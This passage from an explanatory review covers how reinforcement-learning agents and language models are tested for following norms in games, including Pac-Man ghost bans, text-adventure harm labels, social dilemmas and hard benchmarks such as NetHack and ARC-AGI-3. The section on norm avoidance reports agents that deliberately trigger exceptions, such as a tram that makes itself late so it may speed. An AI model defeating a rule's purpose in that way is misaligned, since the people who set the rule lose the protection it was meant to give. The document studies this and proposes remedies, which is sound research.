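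| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 81.7% | 909 | Hungry 0.036, vegan 1.032 |

The vegan agents almost never ate a ghost and won more games than agents without norms. Under the vegetarian norm, PPO committed fewer violations than DQN but was also overly cautious. It ate 0.73 blue ghosts per game, while DQN ate 1.90. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the features made it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart. This can only be part of the explanation, since DQN used the same features.

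The "hungry" and "vegan" norms conflict, and the researchers ranked "hungry" higher, so Pac-Man does best by eating exactly one ghost early in the game and then stopping. PPO came close, averaging 1.03 ghosts per game, while DQN broke the "hungry" norm in two-fifths of its games and rarely won. When the researchers added a duty to stand still for a move after eating a ghost, PPO almost always obeyed it.

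Neufeld and colleagues also trained DQN agents on grey images of the maze. These agents rarely broke the vegan norm, with 0.0009 violations per game. They broke the vegetarian norm about twice as often as the agents with features, because scared ghosts turn pale and their colours are hard to distinguish. The researchers left out the conflicting norms because training on them failed. The penalty for not eating a ghost arrives only when the score reaches 100, and the agents could not connect it to their earlier choices.

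An agent can therefore learn to obey a norm while observing the screen, but in this case the game program sent the automata labels showing when Pac-Man had eaten a ghost and which colour it was. Without such labels, a system that misidentified events would penalise permitted moves and miss violations.

The bolt also compares well with two other recent methods, policy fixes and OFTEN-DEEPRL, which plan with a model of the game. Their published results for the vegan norm are 0.19 and 0.06 violations per game. The bolt needs no such model, but its agents trained on more games.

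### Learning to trigger the exception

An agent that plans ahead can also plan to make a norm stop applying. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance, in which the agent formally follows a norm but defeats its purpose, for instance by deliberately bringing about an exception. Some people did this during the COVID-19 lockdowns by adopting dogs, partly to get around the restrictions on going outside.

Alcaraz noticed the problem while testing π-NoCCHIO, a design in which programs called advisers judge the agent's behaviour during training. The advisers weigh arguments for and against applying a norm in a given situation. An argument can suspend the norm, for example because there is an emergency, and the agent then receives no penalty for breaking it.

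In the thesis's example, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but he may eat an orange ghost next to him to protect himself. Eating ghosts still earns points, so he has a reason to seek out orange ghosts and create the emergency himself. Neither a larger penalty nor a strict order prevents this, because approaching the ghost breaks no rule and eating it is then allowed.

Alcaraz's remedy makes the agent keep track of who caused the exception. The agent learns an additional set of Q-values that estimate how likely each action is to lead to the norm's suspension. It is responsible for the suspension if it chose an action that made this more likely than another available action would have. The simplest version, Lex, then applies a strict order:

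1. Minimise violations of norms that are in force.
2. Minimise breaches of norms that the agent itself caused to be suspended.
3. Maximise the reward.

One test involves an automated tram that may exceed the speed limit only if it is late. An agent that maximises its reward waits at the stop to pick up more passengers, becomes late and then speeds. With Lex, the tram leaves on time. In another test, an obstacle blocks a car's way, which suspends the ban on driving on the pavement. The car did not cause this, so Lex lets it use the pavement even though a legal detour exists. A second version, Lex-C, also tries to reach the goal with as few breaches as possible, so it takes the detour.

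The third version, Lex-O, excuses an agent if the exception arose while it was pursuing another legitimate goal. For example, a household energy system may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has taken less than it needs from a shared pool. If it took less to leave some for its neighbours, Lex-O lets it buy the electricity, but Lex and Lex-C do not. Alcaraz considers buying it the right choice but acknowledges that others may disagree.

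Across six such cases, Lex behaved correctly in four, Lex-C in five, Lex-O in all six and the reward-maximiser in one. The cases were hand-made, with only a few states each and no element of chance, and Alcaraz decided what counted as correct. Lex-C and Lex-O also require the programmer to mark which states count as goals. For games with chance, Alcaraz suggests adding a margin of tolerance to the strict order so that the agent can accept a small risk of breaking a norm.

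## Whether obeying a rule in a game measures ethical behaviour

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what researchers say it measures. A score in Pong validly measures by how much the agent beat its opponent, but it poorly measures how well the agent tracks the ball, since the agent can follow the opponent's paddle instead. A count of eaten ghosts has similar limits. It accurately records how often Pac-Man broke the rule against eating them, but several studies present it as evidence of ethical behaviour, ethical values or benevolence.

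The step from the count to that claim usually stays implicit. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The agent obeys the norm.
2. Obedience costs the agent something, so it isn't just good play.
3. The agent obeys because of what makes the forbidden action wrong.
4. The norm is a moral one.

If all four hold, the agent behaves ethically.

Someone who judges ethical behaviour only by outward conduct does not need the claims about cost and reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik start from such a reading, adopting Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent as anything whose actions can cause moral good or evil, whether or not anyone could hold it responsible. Even on this reading, obeying a rule counts as ethical behaviour only if the agent is really obeying it and the rule is a moral norm.

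### Obedience and its price

The game program counts every ghost an agent eats, so there is good evidence that the agents obey the rule. But the Pac-Man studies trained and tested each agent in the same maze, so the counts don't support a general statement like "This agent doesn't eat ghosts", which suggests that it would refrain elsewhere too.

The ban lowers the highest possible score by 800 points, but whether the agent gives up points it could have scored depends on how the researchers enforce it.

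- **A penalty inside the reward.** The artificial player that Noothigattu and colleagues used for their demonstrations lost more for eating a ghost than it gained, so turning away was simply the more profitable move. The cost appears only in the game score, which the researchers recorded separately.
- **A supervisor that deletes moves.** The agent's Q-values still favour the ghost, so losing that move does cost it reward. However, the supervisor does the obeying.
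- **A strict order.** The agent takes the action with fewer points because the norm comes first. This comes closest to a sacrifice, though the researcher chose the order.

The cost in points helps show that the norm changed the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent resisted a temptation.

### Two agents that never eat ghosts

Knoks and Slavkovik use a charitable donation to show why reasons matter. Someone who gives money to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying responds correctly to the situation, but someone who gives the same amount because most of the doctors have brown eyes does not.

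Suppose that in Pac-Man, edible ghosts are always white, and touching one earns 200 points and destroys it. Two trained agents never touch a white ghost, one because it avoids the colour white and the other because it avoids destroying ghosts. Both agents have zero violations in the ordinary game, and playing more games would not tell them apart.

A researcher could separate them by changing the colour and the outcome independently. Touching the ghost earns 200 points in every version.

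| Version | Edible ghost's colour | Effect of touching it | Agent that avoids white | Agent that avoids destroying ghosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | White | Destroys the ghost | Stays away | Stays away |
| New colour | Green | Destroys the ghost | Eats it | Stays away |
| New outcome | White | Leaves the ghost unharmed | Stays away | Touches it |

Changing the colour shows whether the agent relies on a shortcut, as altered games did for agents trained only on points. The new outcome tests whether the agent responds to what happens to the ghost. This test is fair only if the agent can foresee that outcome. An agent with a fixed policy cannot learn during the test that ghosts now survive, so the researcher would have to show it the new rule beforehand or include the predicted outcome among its features.

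The rule-following agent that Noothigattu and colleagues trained would probably fail the second test, because its features do not describe what a collision does to the ghost. Without retraining, it would keep avoiding scared ghosts even if collisions did them no harm.

An agent that passed both tests might not care about ghosts, since a penalty for each destroyed ghost could produce the same choices. The tests can identify which features of the game control the agent's behaviour, which is enough to distinguish the brown-eyes kind of donor from the other kind.

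Knoks and Slavkovik lose this distinction when they apply their ideas to reinforcement learning, where they call a move fitting if it belongs to the best policy. In the ordinary game, both agents would make the same moves, so they would count as responding equally well.

### What makes a norm a moral one

Knoks and Slavkovik mainly examine when moral words apply to a learning agent at all. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral, legal, prudential and other standards have in common. They hold that any use of "moral" or "ethical" for an agent has to rest on a moral category, and they describe four main classes.

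| Class | Typical words | In the donation example |
|---|---|---|
| Deontic | Right, wrong, required, forbidden | Donating is right |
| Evaluative | Good, bad, better, worse | Donating is better than buying a plane ticket |
| Fittingness | Justified, appropriate | Donating because people are dying is a fitting response |
| Reason-related | Reason for, reason against | The fact that people are dying favours donating |

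Each class also exists outside morality. An action can be right for a person's interests but morally wrong. Any sensible account of a moral situation also has to separate morally relevant features from irrelevant ones, such as the doctors' height or eye colour.

Knoks and Slavkovik then ask what could play these roles in an MDP. They begin with self-interest, treating the agent's reward as what is good for the agent. An action is good in the short run if its reward is positive, and right from the standpoint of self-interest if it belongs to a policy that maximises total reward. Morality needs the same structure but its own reward function. An action is morally right if it belongs to a policy that maximises the moral reward, even if it is wrong from the standpoint of self-interest.

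The reward function that Noothigattu and colleagues inferred from their demonstrations does not fit this scheme. Only one of its four weights concerns the norm, while the others concern dots, winning and losing. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that the function mixes the game's aims with intended moral penalties and represents neither morality nor self-interest. The design therefore provides no basis for calling the resulting policy moral. They add that Noothigattu and colleagues never explicitly call the policy ethical but seem to imply that it is.

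The learned weights support the objection. After rescaling, they are −930 for eating a ghost and −225 for losing. If these were moral weights, losing five games of Pac-Man would be morally worse than eating one ghost.

The mixture is also hard to separate afterwards. If a researcher subtracts the game's points from the rescaled weights and treats the remainder as the moral part, eating a ghost gets −1,130, as it should. But winning gets −447 and losing gets +275, so the supposed moral part would favour losing. This happens because a method can infer only the rough proportions between the weights from demonstrations, and this one recovered even those imperfectly.

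This objection applies to only one design. Neufeld's norm-guided training keeps the penalties for violations separate from the points, so it has the separate function that Knoks and Slavkovik ask for, although they do not discuss it. Moral words could apply to it, provided the rule behind the penalties is a moral rule. That is doubtful for the vegetarian norm, which forbids eating ghosts of one colour, because colour seems as irrelevant as the doctors' eyes.

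### Separate rewards and a fixed ranking

Knoks and Slavkovik judge a design by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues more favourably. The design gives the agent a separate reward function for each of several values and ranks the values in a strict order. One value, achievement, stands for the agent's own task and never ranks first.

Because the moral rewards are separate from the task, moral words can refer to them. Several rewards can also represent several kinds of moral reason. A single number can be used to rank an action that breaks a promise and one that injures someone by how bad they are, but it cannot otherwise distinguish them.

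They still find two faults:

- **The ranking never changes.** A person who has promised to meet a friend for dinner should break the promise to save a drowning child. In other situations, philosophers generally accept, a promise may matter more than someone's welfare. A fixed order cannot represent this.
- **Achievement counts as a moral value.** Knoks and Slavkovik would place it in the domain of self-interest. If it ranks above any of the moral values, the design trains the agent to put its task before that value, and so to act immorally at times.

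The second fault disappears if the agent's own task always comes last, so that the agent picks the most rewarding policy from among the moral ones. Under this strict order, Neufeld's agent never left its starting position in the larger Pac-Man maze, so a design can satisfy the philosophical demand and still produce an agent that does nothing useful.

Knoks and Slavkovik's third example is "Cake or Death", a small problem that Abel and colleagues published in 2016. The agent does not know whether the ethical action is to bake a cake for people or to kill three of them, but it can ask. In one state baking earns 1, and in the other killing earns 3. The best policy is to ask first and then do whichever is ethical. Knoks and Slavkovik consider the problem's "true" ethical reward function a strength, but they call the moral theory behind it very odd, since killing three people can be the right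 thing to do.

Their test checks only whether a design has a place for morality, so the function in this example passes even though it recommends killing. The test leaves it to ethics proper to determine whether the function's content is right. Knoks and Slavkovik say only that, other things being equal, a design is more promising the better it fits these categories.

### The reply that the norm is only a stand-in

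The best defence of the Pac-Man experiments is that they test whether an agent can learn and obey whatever norm it receives, so the argument doesn't depend on ghosts having rights. Noothigattu and colleagues say that they chose the ban as a demonstration, and that the constraints they have in mind can come from laws, regulations, business guidelines, social norms or moral values. A rule about ghosts is a convenient stand-in because it is simple, it conflicts with the score and the program can count violations.

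Knoks and Slavkovik write that researchers who study normative multi-agent systems typically stipulate that certain norms are moral and then examine agents that try to comply with them. In that field, they write, it is natural to call behaviour moral to the extent that it complies with those norms, and the criteria for moral behaviour are clear. They do not adopt this approach themselves, and they doubt that it reflects how philosophers understand morality.

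The reply successfully defends the method, but it treats the experiment as a measure of obedience rather than ethical behaviour. PPO agents trained with the restraining bolt learned both the ban on eating ghosts and the opposite duty to eat one early in the game. They rarely broke either rule, and nothing in the method made one more ethical than the other.

Success with a stand-in rule also may not carry over to real moral norms. Eating a ghost is a single event that the game program reports, whereas moral norms often use words such as "harm". *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) points out that harm remains very difficult to define for a robot because it means different things in different environments. An agent that reliably obeys a ban on one countable event has not faced this problem. Nor has it had to recognise when a norm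 no longer serves its purpose, or when bringing about an exception defeats the norm.

Researchers can avoid much of the dispute by describing their results more narrowly. They need a theory of morality to claim that an agent learned ethical values, but not to report that it ate 43 ghosts in 1,000 games under a ban on eating ghosts.

### The environments in the research literature

Pac-Man is one of many stand-ins. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed research on ethical behaviour in reinforcement learning up to the start of January 2024. They searched seven databases and found 605 results. The review's introduction gives the number of papers left after selection as 62, but its description of the method gives 48. Slavkovik also co-wrote the critique of the Pac-Man study, so the two papers are not independent.

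The reviewers sorted the examples in these papers into five groups:

| Type of example | Number of papers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Moving around while goals or values conflict | 10 | Vegan Pac-Man |
| Sharing resources fairly | 7 | Distributing water among communities |
| Forbidden or preferred states | 6 | A grid with squares the agent must not enter |
| Detailed simulations | 2 | Electricity grids and financial markets |
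| Other | 10 | Asking patients for consent to treatment |

Very few teams used the same environment as another team. Vishwanath and colleagues found substantial reuse only for the resource-sharing examples. Four of the papers on conflicting goals use the same "public civility game", in which agents find rubbish in their way and should put it in a bin instead of throwing it at each other, but one team wrote all four. Two others use vegan Pac-Man.

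As a result, researchers generally compared their ethical agent with an agent that had no ethics, and rarely with one based on a different approach to ethics. Such a comparison can show that a method changes behaviour, but not that it captures ethics better than another method would.

Vishwanath and colleagues also doubted that many of the examples were specifically about ethics. They found it hard to distinguish the grids with forbidden squares from ordinary work on safety or constraints. Other examples seemed to be about preferences, such as a robot chef that learns which meals its owner likes, or an agent that plays Tetris by putting the colours where people want them.

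Most of the papers did not say which ethical theory they followed, and most did not say who had decided what counted as right. The reviewers warn against "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods built around their developers' moral sensibilities. They ask researchers to state their ethical assumptions so that others do not adopt them unknowingly.

### Text adventures with labelled harms

One response is to choose games whose stories already contain murder, theft and rescue. Hendrycks and colleagues built Jiminy Cricket from 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s. The games contain 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code to label the morally significant events.

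Each label records whether an event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft is a 2 and lying is a 1. A failed attempt is rated one degree lower, with a minimum of 1. Hendrycks and colleagues included an event if it mattered under any of five traditions, among them utilitarianism, virtue ethics and the law.

The paper found that the games' own scoring is a poor guide to conduct. Along routes that human experts wrote to reach the full score, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by these labels. Obeying a norm can therefore lower the score, as in Pac-Man.

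Hendrycks and colleagues used a basic agent called CALM, which uses the language model GPT-2 to suggest commands and a form of Q-learning to choose among them. They added an "artificial conscience", a second language model trained on everyday moral judgements. If this model rates a command as immoral, the program subtracts 10 from the command's Q-value, which in effect bans it. Another version used the students' labels instead of the model's ratings.

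The immorality score in the table is the sum of the degrees of all harm to others in an episode. Completion is the share of the available points that the agent earned.

| Player | Immorality | Completion | Immorality per 1% completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice among GPT-2's commands | 2.75 | 0.88% | 3.12 |
| CALM | 3.13 | 3.68% | 0.85 |
| CALM with the artificial conscience | 1.90 | 3.64% | 0.52 |
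| CALM with the true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% | 0.04 |
| Human expert's route | 14.12 | 100% | 0.14 |

The conscience reduced immorality by 39% and barely affected completion. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, which does not match its own table. Two games, Starcross and Moonmist, account for about half of the total reduction, and immorality rose slightly in three others.

The claim that moral behaviour barely reduced progress rests on agents that completed less than 4% of the games. The expert routes avoid most unnecessary wrongdoing but still average 14.12 for wrongdoing, so finishing many of these games seems to require some. The amount ranges from 0 in Deadline to 37.6 in Zork II. An agent that gets stuck near its starting point rarely has to choose between making progress and behaving morally. Hendrycks and colleagues started agents at five different points along the expert routes,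 which exposed CALM to many more labelled events, but it still soon got stuck, so a far more capable agent would provide a better test of the trade-off.

### What the labels leave out

To check the labels, Hendrycks and colleagues had two people classify the same 42 events from three games. The two agreed on the broad category every time and on the degree 95% of the time. The sample is small for a project of this size, and the agreement shows only that people can apply the scheme consistently. The scheme rates killing a small plant and lying both as 1, and two annotators could agree on those ratings even if they were not sound moral judgements.

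Adding up the degrees makes three lies as bad as one killing. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher could use other weights, for example counting murder 100 times as heavily as theft. Such a change could reverse the ranking of two agents if one lies often and the other kills rarely.

The labels also mark an action as bad in one respect, even if something else outweighs it. An agent that lies to save a life receives a 1 for the lie. The rescue goes into a separate category for good done to others, which the main immorality score leaves out. In Knoks and Slavkovik's terms, each label gives a reason against an action. The immorality score adds up only those reasons, while a verdict on the whole action would also have to weigh the reasons for it.

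The artificial conscience also receives only the word "I" followed by the command, with no description of the scene, so "I take the lamp" gets the same rating whether the lamp belongs to the player or to someone else. It answered 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly. It may therefore respond to alarming words much as the agent that avoids white ghosts responds to a colour.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, divides bad conduct into separate measures. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), each action in its games carries labels for points, achievements and three kinds of unethical behaviour:

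- **Ethical violations** are actions that break one of a set of predefined principles. There are 13 types.
- **Disutility** is the extent to which the agent's actions reduce other characters' well-being.
- **Power** is a total of four amounts, which the formula calls watts, money, well-being and influence. The benchmark adds them up over all the scenes of a game and averages the result over several plays.

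Separate measures let a reader see whether an agent that breaks fewer rules also does less damage. The power score is the most questionable measure of ethics among them. It adds its four parts with equal weight, so the total depends on the units used. It also counts money the same way regardless of how the agent got it, and acquiring money or influence is not wrong in itself.

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* uses the ten of MACHIAVELLI's 30 test games that cover the most ethical attributes, with the ten most common types of violation. This selection gives the agents more opportunities to misbehave while preserving the overall mix of attributes. But rates of wrongdoing in these ten games do not show how often an agent would do wrong in the other 20.

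The characters in text games, like the ghosts in an arcade game, cannot suffer. Text games add a wider range of situations described in moral language, so an agent has to recognise theft or cruelty in many forms. They still measure the agent's agreement with labels that somebody chose.

### Social dilemmas

In the arcade and text games, only the agent has a score. A social dilemma has at least two players, each with its own payoff, and if each does what is best for itself, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The harm an agent does to another player then shows up in that player's payoff, so nobody has to label it.

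In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Tennant and colleagues use these payoffs:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 for each | 1 for the agent, 4 for the other |
| **Agent defects** | 4 for the agent, 1 for the other | 2 for each |

Whatever the other player does, the agent earns one point more by defecting. Yet if both defect, each gets 2 instead of 3.

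Tennant and colleagues discuss ways to give an agent moral preferences by changing its reward. One is to combine its payoff with the other player's. If the reward is the sum of the two, cooperating earns 6 against a cooperator and 5 against a defector, while defecting earns 5 and 4, so cooperating is always better by one point. Another is to make the reward depend on earlier moves, for example by penalising the agent for defecting against someone who has just cooperated.

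Cooperation alone does not prove that the agent has such a preference, because the players usually meet repeatedly and a selfish agent may cooperate to avoid retaliation. Suppose the other player starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's previous move, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that always cooperates earns 3 per round, for a discounted total of 30. An agent that always defects earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for a discounted total of 22, so a purely selfish agent does better by cooperating.

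The researcher can remove this motive by replacing the opponent with one that always cooperates. Defecting now earns the agent 4 in every round, for a total of 40, so the selfish agent should switch to defecting. An agent that maximises the sum of both players' payoffs should keep cooperating. As with the ghosts, two agents that behave identically in one game behave differently when the researcher changes a feature that only one of them responds to.

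Tennant and colleagues call these games stark simplifications of reality and leave open which moral values an agent should have and who should decide. The agent has only two actions, so it does not have to work out that an action is harmful. An agent whose reward includes the other player's payoff loses no reward by cooperating, just as the ghost-avoiding agent loses none by avoiding ghosts.

### Language models in the same dilemmas

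Large language models can play these games from a written description, so a researcher can change the moral meaning of a choice without changing its payoff. Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* with the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. They tested a range of frontier models on both games in three moral contexts, where the ethical choice conflicted with the one with the highest payoff.

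The models differed substantially in how often they acted morally. They also differed in how consistent they were between the two games and across moral contexts. Their choices were also affected by how the opponent behaved and by threats to the agent's survival.

Some of this sensitivity may be reasonable, since a person might also treat a partner who cheats differently from one who cooperates. But if a model acts differently when the same payoffs come with a different story, how often it cooperates in one story is a weak measure of any general tendency to act morally. Separate results for each combination of game, context and opponent are more informative than a single average.

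Unlike an agent trained from scratch on payoffs, a language model has probably learned from many texts about the prisoner's dilemma. It may recognise the game and give the answer people usually praise. A researcher could check this by keeping the familiar wording but changing the payoffs so that cooperation hurts both players. A model that responds to the consequences should then stop cooperating.

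## What harder games test that arcade games do not

The Pac-Man agents in the ethics experiments play in one small maze, see all of it and earn points every few moves. Harder games each remove different conveniences from this list, so an agent can do well in one and badly in another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's language model GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, an adventure game that takes people many hours, but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games without instructions.

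### Seven kinds of difficulty

The table compares Breakout with four harder games. In Montezuma's Revenge, also an Atari game, an explorer collects keys and treasure in an underground maze of rooms. NetHack is a dungeon game drawn in text characters. StarCraft II is a real-time war game. In Minecraft, the player gathers materials and builds things in a world of blocks.

| Difficulty | Breakout | Montezuma's Revenge | NetHack | StarCraft II | Minecraft |
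|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead a choice matters | A few bounces | Several rooms | Up to tens of thousands of steps | A whole match | About 24,000 actions to make a diamond tool |
| How often reward arrives | With every brick | Rarely | Often, but points track progress poorly | At the end, as a win or loss | When the researcher's chosen goal is met |
| Hidden information | Almost none | Other rooms | Unexplored dungeon | The opponent's base and army | Everything out of view |
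| Number of actions | 4 | 18 | Over 200 | About 10²⁶ | Many combinations of keys and mouse movements |
| Other players | None | None | None | At least one opponent | Optional |
| Changing levels | Same wall | Same rooms | New dungeon every game | A set of maps | New world every game |
| Rules to discover | Few | Few | Many, but well documented | Many, but well documented | Many, but well documented |

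The NetHack figures come from *AutoMem* (2026), which puts a game at 10,000 to 100,000 steps. DeepMind gave the StarCraft II figure for its agent AlphaStar in 2019, and OpenAI gave the Minecraft figure in 2022.

Long-term planning is hard partly because of the discount factor, γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for about 0.004%. Even with γ = 0.999, a reward 10,000 steps away counts for less than 0.005%. The agent also has to work out which of its earlier actions led to the result, a problem called credit assignment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in NetHack, an action in one part of the dungeon can have unexpected consequences far away.

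Rare rewards make learning hard even in short games, because an agent that has never scored has no reward to learn from. If the first reward requires ten particular moves in a row, an agent choosing at random from 18 actions would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. Real games are easier than this because many sequences of moves lead to the same place, but Montezuma's Revenge is similar enough to this example that the 2015 DQN never scored in it.

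Hidden information requires memory, because the current screen doesn't show everything that matters. An opponent who adapts changes the effects of the agent's moves, so a policy that used to win may start to lose. Memorising a route is useless when the levels change, but the rules stay the same from one level to the next. A player can read about the rules of all five games beforehand, and a language model has probably been trained on them, but ARC-AGI-3 removes this advantage.

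### Atari's hard-exploration games

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall! became the standard tests for rare rewards. In 2019 Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber AI Labs made large gains in both with Go-Explore, which used the emulator's ability to save and restore a game:

1. It shrinks each screen to a coarse image and treats screens with the same coarse image as one place.
2. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached, with a saved game for each.
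3. It picks a place from the archive, restores the saved game and explores from there with random moves.
4. It adds any new places to the archive, along with better routes to old ones.
5. Once it has found a high-scoring route, it trains a neural network to follow that route in a version of the game with randomness.

Without the last step, Go-Explore would only have memorised a sequence of moves, like the Brute. The trained networks averaged more than 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge. When the researchers replaced the coarse images with hand-picked information, such as the room number and the keys held, the average rose to more than 650,000. The best run scored nearly 18 million, above the human world record at the time.

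DeepMind's MuZero, also from 2019, learns a model of the game and uses it to look several moves ahead. The model predicts only the reward, the value of the position and the moves worth considering, without reproducing the screen. After 20 billion frames per game, MuZero had a median human-normalised score of 2,041% over 57 games, but it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Looking ahead in a learned model helps little when the agent has never found a reward for the model to predict.

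In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human reference in all 57 games. It adds a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations and trains a family of policies, some that explore widely and others that concentrate on points. A bandit, like the orchestrator in the Pac-Man study, chooses among them. Agent57 had no failures of this kind, but its median of 1,933% was lower than MuZero's. It needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play at the console's normal speed, to pass the human reference in Skiing.

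Agents' average scores have risen much further since then. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that an agent called LBC averages more than 10,000% of the human reference score, which represents a person with two hours of practice. Agents still fall far short of human world records, so whether Atari counts as mastered depends on which humans are the standard.

### Learning from two hours of play

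It also depends on how much practice the agents get. The Atari 100k benchmark gives an agent 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games. With a frame skip of four, this is 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play (*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, 2025).

In 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, reached a mean of 194% and a median of 109% on this benchmark. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, held the record in mid-2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*. Newer methods do not always do better. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 157% and a median of 71%, both higher than the five related methods in its table, which leaves out the EfficientZero agents. It also used a special setting in Freeway, a game that looks easy but rarely rewards a beginner. The setting keeps the agent from wandering at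 random, which would almost certainly prevent it from ever crossing the road within its 100,000 decisions.

Results vary widely between games. In the next table, the scores for two agents come from *NASDAQ* (2026), and the random and human reference scores come from *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). The last column normalises the better of the two agents' scores.

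| Game | Random | Human | DreamerV3 | NASDAQ | Better agent, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 82 | 75 | About 680% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 10 | 17 | 53% |
| Bank Heist | 14.2 | 753.1 | 398 | 35 | 52% |
| Alien | 227.8 | 7,127.7 | 1,118 | 1,183 | 14% |
| Amidar | 5.8 | 1,719.5 | 97 | 158 | 9% |

*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports better results in Amidar with an ensemble, a group of networks whose estimates the agent averages. The best version scores 292, about a sixth of the way from random play to the human reference score. After two hours of play, agents therefore still score far below people in some of the maze games that researchers use to study agents' behaviour.

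### What a saturated benchmark can still show

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum, or so far past the reference, that differences between them mean little. Once one agent has beaten the human reference in every game, a second agent that does the same is not evidence of further progress on that measure. If the second agent has a mean score of 6,000% instead of 5,000%, the difference may come from extreme scores in a few games.

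An agent's behaviour is easier to interpret when it scores well. If an agent can hardly play, it is hard to tell what its obedience to a norm means, as in the moral text adventures, where agents soon got stuck. A competent Pac-Man agent, by contrast, has regular opportunities to break the rule. Tosch and colleagues also relied on competence when they tested aiming in Breakout. Their better agent played the ordinary game well, so they could rule out general incompetence as the reason it aimed slowly.

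However, saturation does not make these agents' behaviour representative. An agent with the equivalent of 41 years of practice in one game has had far more chance to fit that game's details than an agent with two hours. To study how agents behave while they are still learning, a researcher would have to stop training early.

### StarCraft II and Minecraft

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II in 2019 and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the official ladder. It first learned from recordings of human matches, then played against a league of other versions of itself. Some of those versions were trained to find weaknesses in the main agent, which kept it from learning to beat only one kind of opponent.

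Minecraft has no score, so researchers usually measure progress by milestones such as collecting a diamond. This requires a series of tools, each made from materials the player must find first. DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect a diamond without human recordings or a hand-made sequence of easier tasks. It learns a model of the game and practises inside that model. Collecting a diamond is a small part of what people do in Minecraft, so this result is weaker evidence of mastery than AlphaStar's ranking in StarCraft II.

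### Language models in NetHack

NetHack remains far from solved. Language models usually play it through BALROG, a benchmark of six puzzles and games that supplies the map, the inventory and the game's messages as text. Points in NetHack are a poor guide to progress, so BALROG bases its score on records of human games. As *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) describes, it takes the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the agent reached, and the score is the share of human players at that stage who went on to win. A score of 25% therefore means that a quarter of those players won, not that the agent completed a quarter of the game.

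An agent could score well on this measure by rushing down the stairs to a deep level, even if its character is too weak to survive there. People in the records who reached the same level had probably built up stronger characters.

In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a log of everything they had seen and done, and let them search it with short programs. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and the record of a long game exceeds that limit. Summaries save space but can omit a detail that matters thousands of moves later. With the full log, the model can look up that detail when it needs it.

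The best single game reached 25.7%, up from a previous published best of 20.6%. Fox and colleagues also let an agent play five games in a row on the same random seed and keep its log from one game to the next. The best game in such a series reached 40.8%, and agents with a log scored up to 2.2 times as high as a similar agent without one. Part of this gain may come from knowing what lies ahead, since a fixed seed can repeat the same surroundings. The results are also the best of several attempts, so they overstate how well the agent would do in a typical game.

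Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found less improvement. Models repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, and Epoch AI saw little evidence that they learned from experience. Both results can be right, because the games differ and the models playing the board game may have lacked a searchable log that would have helped them improve. The report was published before the newest models came out.

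### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out a game's rules. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation built 135 new games for it, 25 of them public. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the screen as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo action and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the objects are, what the actions do or how to win. The games wait for each move, so fast reactions don't help. Their designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols.

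ARC-AGI-3 is hard mainly because players are not told the rules or goals. The games are otherwise simple. They are deterministic, have no human opponents and take people about 20 minutes at most. Failures are therefore easier to interpret than in NetHack, where almost everything is hard at once.

The score for a level compares the number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115%

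If a person needs 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, so an agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores:

(1 + 2 + 3) ÷ (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 40%

An agent that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. A low score can therefore mean that the agent didn't understand the game or that it was slow to understand it.

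The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but it only included games that at least two of ten testers had completed. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

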